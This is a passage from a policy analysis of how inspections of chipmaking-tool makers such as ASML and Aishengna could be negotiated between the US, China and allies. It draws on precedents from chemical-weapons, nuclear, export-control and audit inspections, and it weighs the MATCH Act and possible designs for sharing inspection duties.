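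A small exemption, equal for both sides, might be tolerable. By the figures used earlier, one ASML immersion machine could make enough exposures for 60,000 finished wafers a year. If each side could exempt one such machine, inspectors could add 60,000 wafers a year to their estimate of that side's maximum output. Many older defence fabs use wafers smaller than 300 millimetres, so their etching and deposition tools would need no exemption.

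Inspectors could visit larger defence fabs under managed access. Staff would remove the wafers and switch off the screens that show how each chip is made, and inspectors would read the serial numbers on the machines. The inspectors would learn how many machines the fab had but not what it made with them. The Pentagon and the PLA might still object that the count revealed how fast they could replace their weapons. Neither government should have to say which machines serve its armed forces, so the declaration form should not ask who buys the finished chips.

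## China's record with foreign inspection

China has let foreign inspectors visit chemical plants, nuclear sites and companies that buy American goods, and examine the files of its audit firms. Most of this experience applies to toolmakers only by analogy, because the inspectors were looking for chemicals, uranium or accounting failures. But in late 2022 American officials cleared two toolmakers, SMEE and a subsidiary of Naura, after checking how they used American goods.

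### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same rules for China as for every other member. China declares its relevant plants each year, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them under the procedures described earlier.

China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It adds that no other member had received as many inspections or declared as many industrial sites. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, put the number of inspections at industrial sites at more than 540 by March 2026.

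The number of industrial inspections is a better guide to how China treats inspectors than the overall total. Many of the other inspections concern chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. These inspections accounted for 107 of the first 467, and China has an obvious interest in them because it wants Japan to finish destroying the weapons.

The number of inspections in China is less impressive relative to the size of its chemical industry. In 2015 China had a quarter of the world's declared industrial sites, according to its report on the convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. The total number of industrial inspections it has hosted rose by just over 30 between the end of 2024 and March 2026, or roughly 27 a year. The OPCW plans to conduct 241 industrial inspections worldwide in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session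 of the Conference of States Parties*. At its recent pace, China would host about 11 percent of them.

The convention's limits explain at least part of this gap. In 2016 inspectors visited eight Chinese plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals, seven that handled Schedule 3 chemicals and 13 other chemical plants. The last two groups account for 20 visits, the most that any member has to accept at such plants in a year.

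Inspectors at these plants mostly looked at equipment and records. They took samples at only one of the 28 industrial sites they visited in 2016. Chinese officials also play a large part, since central and local governments join the company in every inspection. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the national office for the convention is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with others in the provinces and in some cities and counties.

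The same ministry oversees the state chip fund and has decades of experience with foreign inspectors, so it would be a natural choice to organise inspections of toolmakers. But it is also trying to build up the industry, and its officials might warn a favoured company about what inspectors planned to check.

Shen also told the OPCW that China's industrial inspections had left "zero outstanding issue". This is weak evidence of compliance, because the claim comes from the inspected government and the public can't see the inspectors' reports under the convention's secrecy rules. It is better evidence that the inspection routine works, because other members would probably have complained by now if Chinese officials had regularly blocked inspectors.

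China's objections concern what the OPCW does beyond routine inspections. Shen argued that the OPCW exceeds its powers under the convention by having a team that identifies who used chemical weapons. China also wants to change industrial inspections. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025) calls for measures to "optimize inspection arrangements" but does not specify them.

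By analogy, China might accept inspectors who count lenses and report that three are missing, but resist letting them declare that Aishengna had cheated. The agreement could leave that judgement to its member governments. Each side would then probably defend its own companies, so the inspectors' report would need to be detailed enough for outsiders to judge.

The United States accepted the same text of the Chemical Weapons Convention as China but added exceptions in its own law. The 1998 act implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. China could ask for the same exceptions in an agreement on chipmaking tools. A right to refuse any inspection would damage such an agreement far more than it damages the convention, because a country may have only one or two lithography plants.

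### Nuclear sites

As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China has much lighter obligations to the IAEA than most countries. Its voluntary offer of inspections took effect in 1989. China gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities and can add or remove them. The IAEA chooses which of these to inspect and has picked only a few, including a small research reactor near Beijing and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi that uses Russian centrifuges. Inspectors there have used the normal methods of checking records and measuring material, but they have had no right to visit military sites or civilian sites that China left off the list.

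China's Additional Protocol took effect in 2002, earlier than any other nuclear-weapon state's. It mainly covers China's nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, which helps the IAEA look for secret programmes in those countries. It requires much less information about China's domestic industry than the equipment reports in the model protocol would.

China got much more favourable terms than Japan, which has no nuclear weapons. Its terms are closer to those of the United States, but the American offer covers all civilian facilities except those of direct national security significance, while China's covers only the ones it chooses to list. The IAEA has little reason to press for more access in either country, because both are already known to have nuclear weapons.

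This makes the nuclear record a poor test of how China would react to demanding inspections. But the record does show the danger of relying on a voluntary offer for chipmaking tools, since China could leave Aishengna's plant off its list.

Under a separate arrangement with eight other countries, China voluntarily published yearly figures for its stock of civilian plutonium. It stopped after the 2016 figures, while it was expanding the industry that produces and uses plutonium. If China promised to publish its tool shipments voluntarily, it could likewise stop just as its tool production became large enough to matter.

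### American checks on exported goods

The United States also checks some of the goods it sells to China. In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign company to confirm that it is a reliable buyer and is using American goods as agreed. A check can take place before or after a shipment, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry agreed on procedures for visits to Chinese buyers (U.S. government, 2004). The agreement was one-sided, covering American exports to China but not Chinese exports to the United States. China had obstructed such visits for years, but they became more routine within six months of the agreement, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004).

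The cooperation did not last. An American official later told the Senate that, by October 2022, China had not allowed a check for more than two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the checks, but its inspections in China need permission from the state, as IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* points out.

On 7 October 2022 BIS began giving foreign governments 60 days to arrange a check on a company. If a government missed that deadline, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List, which makes buying American goods slower and harder. If the government still had not arranged the check after another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made a foreign government's sustained refusal to cooperate an explicit reason for adding a company to the Entity List, even if the company had done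 nothing wrong.

China responded quickly, and BIS completed more than 130 checks there in the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The Commerce Department's head of export enforcement was still praising China's cooperation in September 2024, as reported in The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

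The threat of listing seems to be the main reason that checks resumed, at least at first. The end of China's coronavirus lockdowns may also have helped, since The Star dates the improvement from then. But China lifted most of its restrictions only in December 2022, and BIS had already cleared 26 Chinese organisations by the middle of that month.

Cooperation was still incomplete after the threat. In 2023 BIS added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List because nobody had scheduled their checks in time, according to written testimony by Kurland (2024), an export enforcement official. In August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese parties from the list.

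BIS has not made full use of its access either. Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reviewed checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. It found that managers had not made sure that open checks were carried out and had not used completed checks effectively to hold possible violators accountable. The number of completed checks may therefore make the system look stricter than it is. Avellar attributes BIS's verification problems largely to its small budget and outdated technology.

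### The Naura subsidiary

The nearest precedent for inspecting a Chinese toolmaker involves Beijing Naura Magnetoelectric Technology, a Naura subsidiary. BIS put it on the Unverified List on 7 October 2022, along with 30 other Chinese organisations. American exporters could no longer use licence exceptions to supply it. They also had to report every shipment of controlled goods electronically and get a signed statement from the company before any sale that did not need a licence.

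BIS did not say why it had been unable to check this company. It lists companies when it cannot find them, when they cannot show it the goods, or when their governments refuse to arrange a visit. China had blocked all checks for more than two years, so the Chinese government was probably responsible.

Ten weeks later, BIS removed the subsidiary from the list because it had verified that the company was a legitimate and reliable buyer, according to the bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). BIS's press release *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) credited the Chinese government with cooperating on the checks that led to the removals.

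In December, BIS also removed at least ten of the other organisations it had listed on 7 October. The same rule moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Russia had prevented BIS from checking them. Chinese officials could therefore see that BIS would carry out its threat.

The check at Naura was much narrower than a toolmaker inspection would be, because BIS wanted to know what the company was doing with American goods. A company normally has to show officials the goods or prove where they went, but BIS has no right to count the company's own products or examine its sales to Chinese fabs. BIS did not describe the visit, so outsiders do not know which rooms or records its officials saw.

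SMEE gained no relief from passing a check, because BIS put it on the Entity List the same day. The two decisions were legally consistent, since the first concerned whether BIS could verify SMEE as a buyer and the second concerned the military purpose of its purchases. But a toolmaker deciding whether to admit inspectors would notice the outcome. Cooperation didn't protect the Naura group for long either, as BIS listed Naura itself two years later.

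The United States has since used up much of this leverage. Its threat worked in 2022 because Naura could still lose its normal access to American goods. Now that Naura, SMEE and SiCarrier are all on the Entity List, threatening to list them would achieve nothing. Washington could offer to remove them in exchange for inspections, but removal requires a unanimous vote of the committee that manages the list.

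### Audit firms

China refused for years to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect its audit firms. The PCAOB, an American regulator, checks the work of firms that audit companies listed in the United States. According to The Accountant, part of the difficulty was that Chinese law requires companies to keep records of business done in China inside the country.

In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires American regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it lacked the access it needed in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put hundreds of Chinese companies at risk of losing their American listings.

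On 12 August 2022 five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life, the Aluminum Corporation of China and a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai. Two weeks later the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

The companies gave commercial reasons for leaving, but the timing suggests that Beijing also wanted to keep their future audits away from American inspectors. If so, China made the agreement easier to accept by first removing some of its most sensitive companies from it. A toolmaker could not leave so easily if an agreement covered everyone building such machines in China. But the government could try something similar by moving a sensitive project to an exempt military site before the agreement took effect.

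China's securities regulator presented the deal as reciprocal, with each side allowed to inspect relevant audit firms in the other's territory. The reciprocity gave China little in practice, because very few American firms audit companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Beijing may still have valued the wording, which let it tell the Chinese public that it had not given in to a one-sided demand.

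The PCAOB's first inspections took nine weeks between September and November 2022, according to TMTPost. It chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. Its staff questioned people and read complete audit files. They did all the fieldwork in Hong Kong, even for the mainland firm. An inspectorate for chipmaking tools could also examine invoices in Hong Kong, but it would have to visit the mainland to see the machines.

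Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that the PCAOB attributed its access to the threat of delisting. This explanation is convincing, even though the regulator had an interest in praising a law that gave it more power. Prentice and Price of Reuters describe more than a decade of negotiations before the first inspections, but China agreed less than two years after Congress passed the law.

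The inspectors found unacceptable deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed, according to Nicodemus. In each of the seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its conclusions. These findings are good evidence that the inspectors' access was real, because the results would probably have been better if Chinese officials had been able to choose or clean up the files.

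Bamboo Works' *U.S. gives failing marks to independent auditors of New York-listed Chinese companies* quotes the PCAOB's chair as saying that such results were common in countries facing their first inspections. The results do not prove that the companies had falsified their accounts. Inspectors should likewise expect many errors in the first declarations of both Chinese and Western toolmakers, without assuming that anyone is cheating.

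Coverage then grew quickly. The two firms audited 40 percent, by market share, of the US-listed Chinese companies whose auditors were in China or Hong Kong. CFO Dive reports that the PCAOB expected to reach 99 percent by the end of 2023, and that the first round included companies in "sensitive industries". In 2023 the PCAOB penalised two PwC firms and a smaller mainland firm.

Inspections have continued, although the PCAOB has become less active. It published inspection reports on the mainland firm Da Hua and on BDO in Hong Kong in December 2025, and on KPMG in Hong Kong in January 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). In July 2026 it barred a small Hong Kong firm, Zhen Hui, over failures in six audits and fined the firm and its managing partner $60,000. This was the PCAOB's first enforcement order since January (Ho, 2026).

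The decline extends beyond China. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) argues that inspectors may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest audit firms. Chinese auditors would then face weaker scrutiny even if Beijing kept all its 2022 promises.

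BIS and the PCAOB both obtained access through American pressure and then depended on American budgets and political support to use it. An inspectorate with guaranteed funding from all the member states would be less exposed to changes in American politics. It would also be harder for any one government to defund when inspections became inconvenient for its own companies.

### The four cases compared

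The table treats an arrangement as coerced if China agreed or resumed cooperation after a specific threat to its companies.

| Case | Equal terms? | Coerced? | Real access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes in the text, though American law adds exceptions | No | Yes, at declared plants and within yearly limits |
| IAEA safeguards | No, lighter for China than for states without nuclear weapons | No | Only at civilian sites that China listed and the IAEA chose |
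| US end-use checks | No, only the United States inspects | Not in 2004, but yes after October 2022 | Limited to American goods and dependent on Chinese permission |
| PCAOB audit inspections | Reciprocal on paper, one-sided in practice | Yes | Yes, to complete audit files, but five state-owned companies left New York first |

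## Whether the terms must be equal, and what equal means

The argument for equal terms is that China rejects rules that apply only to China, so it would refuse an agreement that sent inspectors to Aishengna and Naura but not to ASML and Lam Research.

The second step is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on the first. The conclusion is only that Western toolmakers would have to admit inspectors too, and the two sides' duties could still differ. A government that refused to be the only one to admit inspectors might still accept more visits than its rivals if it got something in return.

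### What Chinese officials object to

Chinese officials often complain of discrimination in the chip trade. In 2025 the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into American chip measures, including export controls. In June 2026 a ministry spokesperson urged Washington to stop "discriminatory measures against China", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). When the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips that November, the ministry threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

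The reciprocity clause in China's Data Security Law and the wording of the 2022 audit agreement point the same way.

This is only indirect evidence about inspections, because the ministry was protesting against countries that refuse to sell things to China, and nobody had asked it to admit inspectors to a chipmaking tool factory. Some reports also make the Chinese position sound broader than it is. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that both leaders agreed in November 2026 that relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", but in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi uses those words about joint work against drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud.

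In arms control, China has argued for unequal duties when it was the weaker party. For years it has declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It could make the same argument about lithography, since ASML sells about 177 immersion and EUV machines a year and Aishengna planned about five for 2026. China might then ask for lighter duties until its industry had caught up.

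Chinese experts also link AI cooperation to export controls. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the friction its new chip rules had caused. He was not discussing inspections, but a Chinese negotiator could easily make the same demand before opening a factory to inspectors.

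### Unequal terms that China has accepted

China does not always refuse one-sided rules. It has accepted American end-use checks and audit inspections that were one-sided at least in practice, though sometimes only under threat.

The record better supports a weaker claim, that China accepts one-sided inspection when refusing would mean losing something it values. In 2022 it stood to lose access to American goods and investors. Washington has already used up most of its leverage over the Chinese toolmakers. Aishengna has no American shareholders, and its purpose is to free Chinese fabs from foreign suppliers.

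The United States could put pressure on the fabs instead. SMIC and CXMT still depend on foreign machines, and it could offer them continued access if China admitted inspectors to its tool factories. But China has let inspections lapse before, and a tool agreement would need to last as long as the machines, which is decades.

Equal terms are therefore not strictly necessary, but without them Washington would have to offer or threaten more, and Beijing would have more reason to withdraw later.

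### Equal rules, burden and assurance

If every toolmaker filed the same form and admitted inspectors under the same rules, both ASML and Aishengna could reasonably claim to carry the heavier burden. ASML would do far more work in total, because it would have about 35 entries for each one from Aishengna, but Aishengna could do much more work per machine. If each company spent €3 million a year on lawyers, security staff and a reading room, plus €10,000 for each machine (both figures are invented), ASML would pay €4.77 million for 177 machines, or about €27,000 each. Aishengna would pay €3.05 million for five, or €610,000 each.

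The same form would also reveal more about Aishengna, which publishes nothing, than about ASML. Equalizing the burden might therefore require different rules for small companies, such as shared funding or a longer delay before the inspectorate publishes their totals.

Equal assurance can require very different numbers of checks. Suppose both sides want a 90 percent chance of noticing when declared machines that could finish about 290,000 wafers a year have gone missing. Under the earlier assumptions, five of ASML's best immersion machines have that output, and finding at least one gap when five of 177 are missing takes 65 checks. If Aishengna's machines handled only 100 wafers an hour, each could finish 17,500 wafers a year, and 17 would have to disappear to make the same difference. With 17 of 20 missing, two random checks would give a 98 percent chance of finding at least one gap.

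The inspectorate would need very few checks on Aishengna's declared machines. Western governments would worry mainly about machines that Aishengna never declared. To be equally sure that neither company had undeclared machines, inspectors would have to watch Aishengna's gate more closely than ASML's, because ASML's lens supplier is independent and Aishengna's may not be. Beijing would probably see the extra scrutiny as discrimination, even if the inspectorate had a good technical reason for it.

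Negotiators could avoid some of this by writing the reason into the rule. A toolmaker would need a gate count if its lens supplier had the same owner or answered to the same government, while one with an independent supplier could use the supplier's records instead. Cymer, the light-source maker that ASML owns, would not qualify as independent. The rule would still affect mostly China, but a Chinese toolmaker could avoid the gate count by buying lenses abroad, if foreign governments allowed it.

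### The MATCH Act

Equal inspections would leave export controls in place. ASML could still buy parts from almost anywhere, while the United States tried to cut Aishengna off from them. Beijing's best example of this unequal treatment would be the MATCH Act, which is meant to stop adversaries from buying essential chipmaking tools that they cannot build themselves, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

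The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. Senate, goes well beyond the five Chinese chipmakers it names. It would ban exports to any facility owned by a China-headquartered company that makes or develops chipmaking equipment. The ban would cover AMEC, which twice got off the Pentagon's list of military companies, simply because it is a Chinese toolmaker.

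Both chambers' texts would also cover foreign machines. They give American officials a deadline to persuade allies to adopt the same controls. If an ally has not done so by then, the Commerce Department must extend American rules to that country's machines that contain any controlled American content. The deadline was 150 days in the Senate version and 240 days in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets.

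The allies object to this almost as strongly as China does. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner saying that allies must agree controls with each other. People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and has an obvious interest in publicising the dispute, but IO+, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, also reports that the Dutch government wants the bill withdrawn.

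#### Servicing

Servicing matters most to an inspectorate, because the engineers who visit Chinese fabs can confirm where ASML's machines are. The Senate version defines servicing broadly to include installation, repair, software updates, remote diagnosis and training. All of these would need a licence, which American officials would have a policy of refusing.

Congress has since softened this. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools but would no longer face an outright ban. The difference could be small in practice, since under the House text officials would have reviewed servicing applications with a presumption of denial.

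A ban could make Chinese tools harder to track. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports a pseudonymous lithography veteran's prediction that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take them apart. One pseudonymous source is weak evidence, but if the prediction came true, machines whose locations are known would pass to a company that publishes nothing.

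The licence requirement could instead support an inspection agreement. Washington could promise to approve servicing for any machine whose serial number and address China had declared. The service engineer would confirm both at each visit and send the result to the inspectorate. A Chinese fab that hid a machine would have to maintain it without ASML. Fabs would accept this more readily if the engineer reported only the serial number and address.

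#### Where the bill stands

The bill is now close to becoming law. In December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The final wording could differ from both earlier texts, though the sources said changes were minimal.

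MOFCOM said in April that the bill would disrupt chip supply chains, and promised to assess how it affected China. Beijing also prepared a legal response that month, when the State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with unlawful effects outside their own territory. IO+ reports that foreign companies could face heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. These penalties would add to the conflicting demands on ASML's service engineers.

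If the bill passes, American negotiators would have less to offer. Both texts let Washington lift its controls on an ally's machines once the ally adopts equivalent rules, but neither lets it lift them if China accepts inspections. Congress would have to pass another law to allow that, unless the final version gives enough discretion over licences. The House text would expire after five years, which would at least give negotiators a date to work towards.

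The bill could also distort declarations. The House text has agencies review every year which tools China cannot make in large numbers and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. If declarations by Naura and AMEC showed that Chinese etching tools met both tests, the agencies might stop restricting the foreign equivalents, and the two companies would lose their protection from foreign competition. Chinese toolmakers would therefore have a commercial reason to understate their output, besides their fear of sanctions.

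### Why Western governments and companies might agree

Washington, The Hague and Tokyo would be admitting inspectors who answered partly to Beijing, and each would want something for it.

The United States would learn where Chinese fabs have moved their machines and how many Aishengna builds, which it cannot get from ASML's records. It accepted Soviet inspectors at Magna for a similar reason, in exchange for sending its own to Votkinsk.

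Some American politicians would still prefer to withhold the tools. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claimed in April that without them China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to for years. If he is right, Washington would learn little it needed to know from inspections in Shanghai. But Chinese fabs are buying a growing share of their tools from domestic suppliers. If that continues, export controls will restrict less of China's equipment each year, and inspections will become more valuable.

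The Dutch government might see an agreement as protection from American pressure. It could join on condition that the United States did not apply the MATCH Act to Dutch machines under inspection. ASML would benefit too, since China provided 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its service business in China is worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+.

Japan has a similar commercial interest, because Tokyo Electron gets an even larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. But a company that fears losing Chinese customers might be reluctant to report their machines, so Japan would probably want the agreement to seal customers' names.

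The companies' main objection would be the risk of theft. They would accept international inspectors with experience of optics more easily than officials from China's industry ministry, which is trying to build rivals to them. China could nominate some of the staff, and the host country could refuse individuals. China would probably insist that at least a few Chinese inspectors work in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. If the Netherlands refused every Chinese inspector, China could do the same to Western ones, and each side would depend on inspectors from countries that neither fully trusted.

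### The legal authority they would need

A promise between presidents would not give inspectors the legal right to enter a factory. In the United States, either two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty or Congress would have to approve the agreement through an ordinary law. Congress would also have to create a procedure for inspecting companies that refused entry, since the Constitution generally requires officials to have consent or a warrant before they search a business. The law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is a model for this, apart from its national security exception.

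American export law could also obstruct inspections, because letting a foreign citizen see controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country, even inside the United States. A Chinese inspector who looked inside a machine at Applied Materials might need an export licence that American officials would normally refuse. Congress would have to exempt authorised inspections, and the exemption should cover only the areas and documents that the agreement opens to inspectors.

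The Netherlands and Japan would need parliamentary approval and laws that let inspectors enter private premises. The European Union might also have to take part, because trade policy is largely its responsibility. All these laws should override confidentiality clauses in the toolmakers' contracts. Otherwise TSMC could sue ASML for disclosing the serial numbers and addresses of its machines.

Even with Dutch consent, the Commerce Department could use the machines' American parts as grounds to forbid a delivery or service visit that the agreement provided for. Washington would have to promise not to use its export rules to obstruct inspections anywhere, including in countries where it had no inspectors of its own.

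### Four ways to share the duties

The table compares four possible designs.

| Design | How it treats the two sides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical duties | Same forms and visits for every maker | Exposes most of Aishengna's business from the first year |
| Thresholds by capability | More duties for makers of more capable machines | Makers may understate what their machines can do |
| Phased entry | Same duties in the end, in several stages | Machines built in the early stages could stay hidden |
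| National inspections with international checks | Each state inspects its own companies | Depends on governments that own some of the companies |

**Identical duties** would be the easiest to defend in public, because neither Beijing nor Congress could say that the other side had better terms on paper. But both would soon notice that the effects were unequal, and the inspectorate would have no flexibility to reduce them.

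**Thresholds by capability** could put EUV machines in the top tier, immersion machines in the middle and other covered tools at the bottom. Inspectors might check every EUV machine at its fab each year, check a sample of immersion machines, and rely mainly on records for the rest. For now, only ASML would have machines in the top tier, including 48 from its 2025 sales. The Shenzhen project would join that tier once it had a working machine, without any change to the agreement. This would give Beijing the lighter duties it might ask for, based on capability rather than nationality.

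A threshold based on a company's size would be much easier to evade. If makers of fewer than 20 machines a year were exempt, Shanghai could split Aishengna's planned 20 machines between two companies and declare no machines.

**Phased entry** would give companies time to prepare and governments time to build trust. Chinese officials might propose that their toolmakers join only after building, say, 25 immersion machines. Aishengna reportedly plans to reach that number at the end of 2027. Under the earlier assumptions, those 25 machines could finish about 1.4 million wafers a year before anyone had inspected the machines.

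It would be safer to delay the inspections but not the declarations. Every toolmaker and fab would list all its machines in the first year. Inspectors would start visiting fabs in the second year and tool factories in the third. Washington could ease export controls at each stage, starting with servicing and removing toolmakers from the Entity List last. China could still leave after taking the early benefits, but it would give up the larger ones.

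**National inspections** would need the fewest new laws and keep most secrets within each country. Chinese officials would inspect Aishengna, Dutch officials would inspect ASML, and an international body would repeat some of the checks. Suppose Chinese inspectors confirm all 20 of Aishengna's declared machines, but two confirmations are false. An international team that rechecked seven machines would have a 59 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. Rechecking 14 would raise the chance to 92 percent, but the national inspection would then save very little work.

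The international team would also choose its sample from the national inspectors' list, so it could never pick a machine those inspectors had agreed to leave out. China's industry ministry would have reasons to protect the companies it inspected, and American and Dutch officials might too. This design would be good enough for etching chambers, since there are too many for a small international body to count, but for lithography it would give the least assurance of the four designs.

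The best arrangement for lithography would probably combine duties tiered by capability with a phased start. ASML would have heavier duties while it had the better machines, China would disclose all its machines from the beginning, and inspections would increase as China received relief from export controls. Beijing might still reject this if it considered any foreign inspector at Aishengna unacceptable, and Washington might reject it because of the export control relief.

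### The 2026 US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI but have not announced any talks about inspecting toolmakers. After Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The US government calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government calls it the AI dialogue and promises the exchange "in November 2026".

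On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", so both Washington and Beijing use this language.

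Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The meeting may have counted as the exchange due by November, and it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The agreement is a statement of principle, and neither government has explained how the other could check it.

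Each president's position would make an agreement on chipmaking tools difficult in a different way. Xi called for more coordination on the safety risks of AI while his government was threatening to retaliate over chip controls. Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position leaves room for a bilateral agreement, but one on toolmakers would also need the Netherlands and Japan, which are not part of the dialogue.

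Export controls remain the most contentious subject. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries could make progress on farm trade much more easily than on AI and chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule both run only until 10 January 2027, so the two leaders will probably have to decide whether to extend them before discussing anything as ambitious as inspections.
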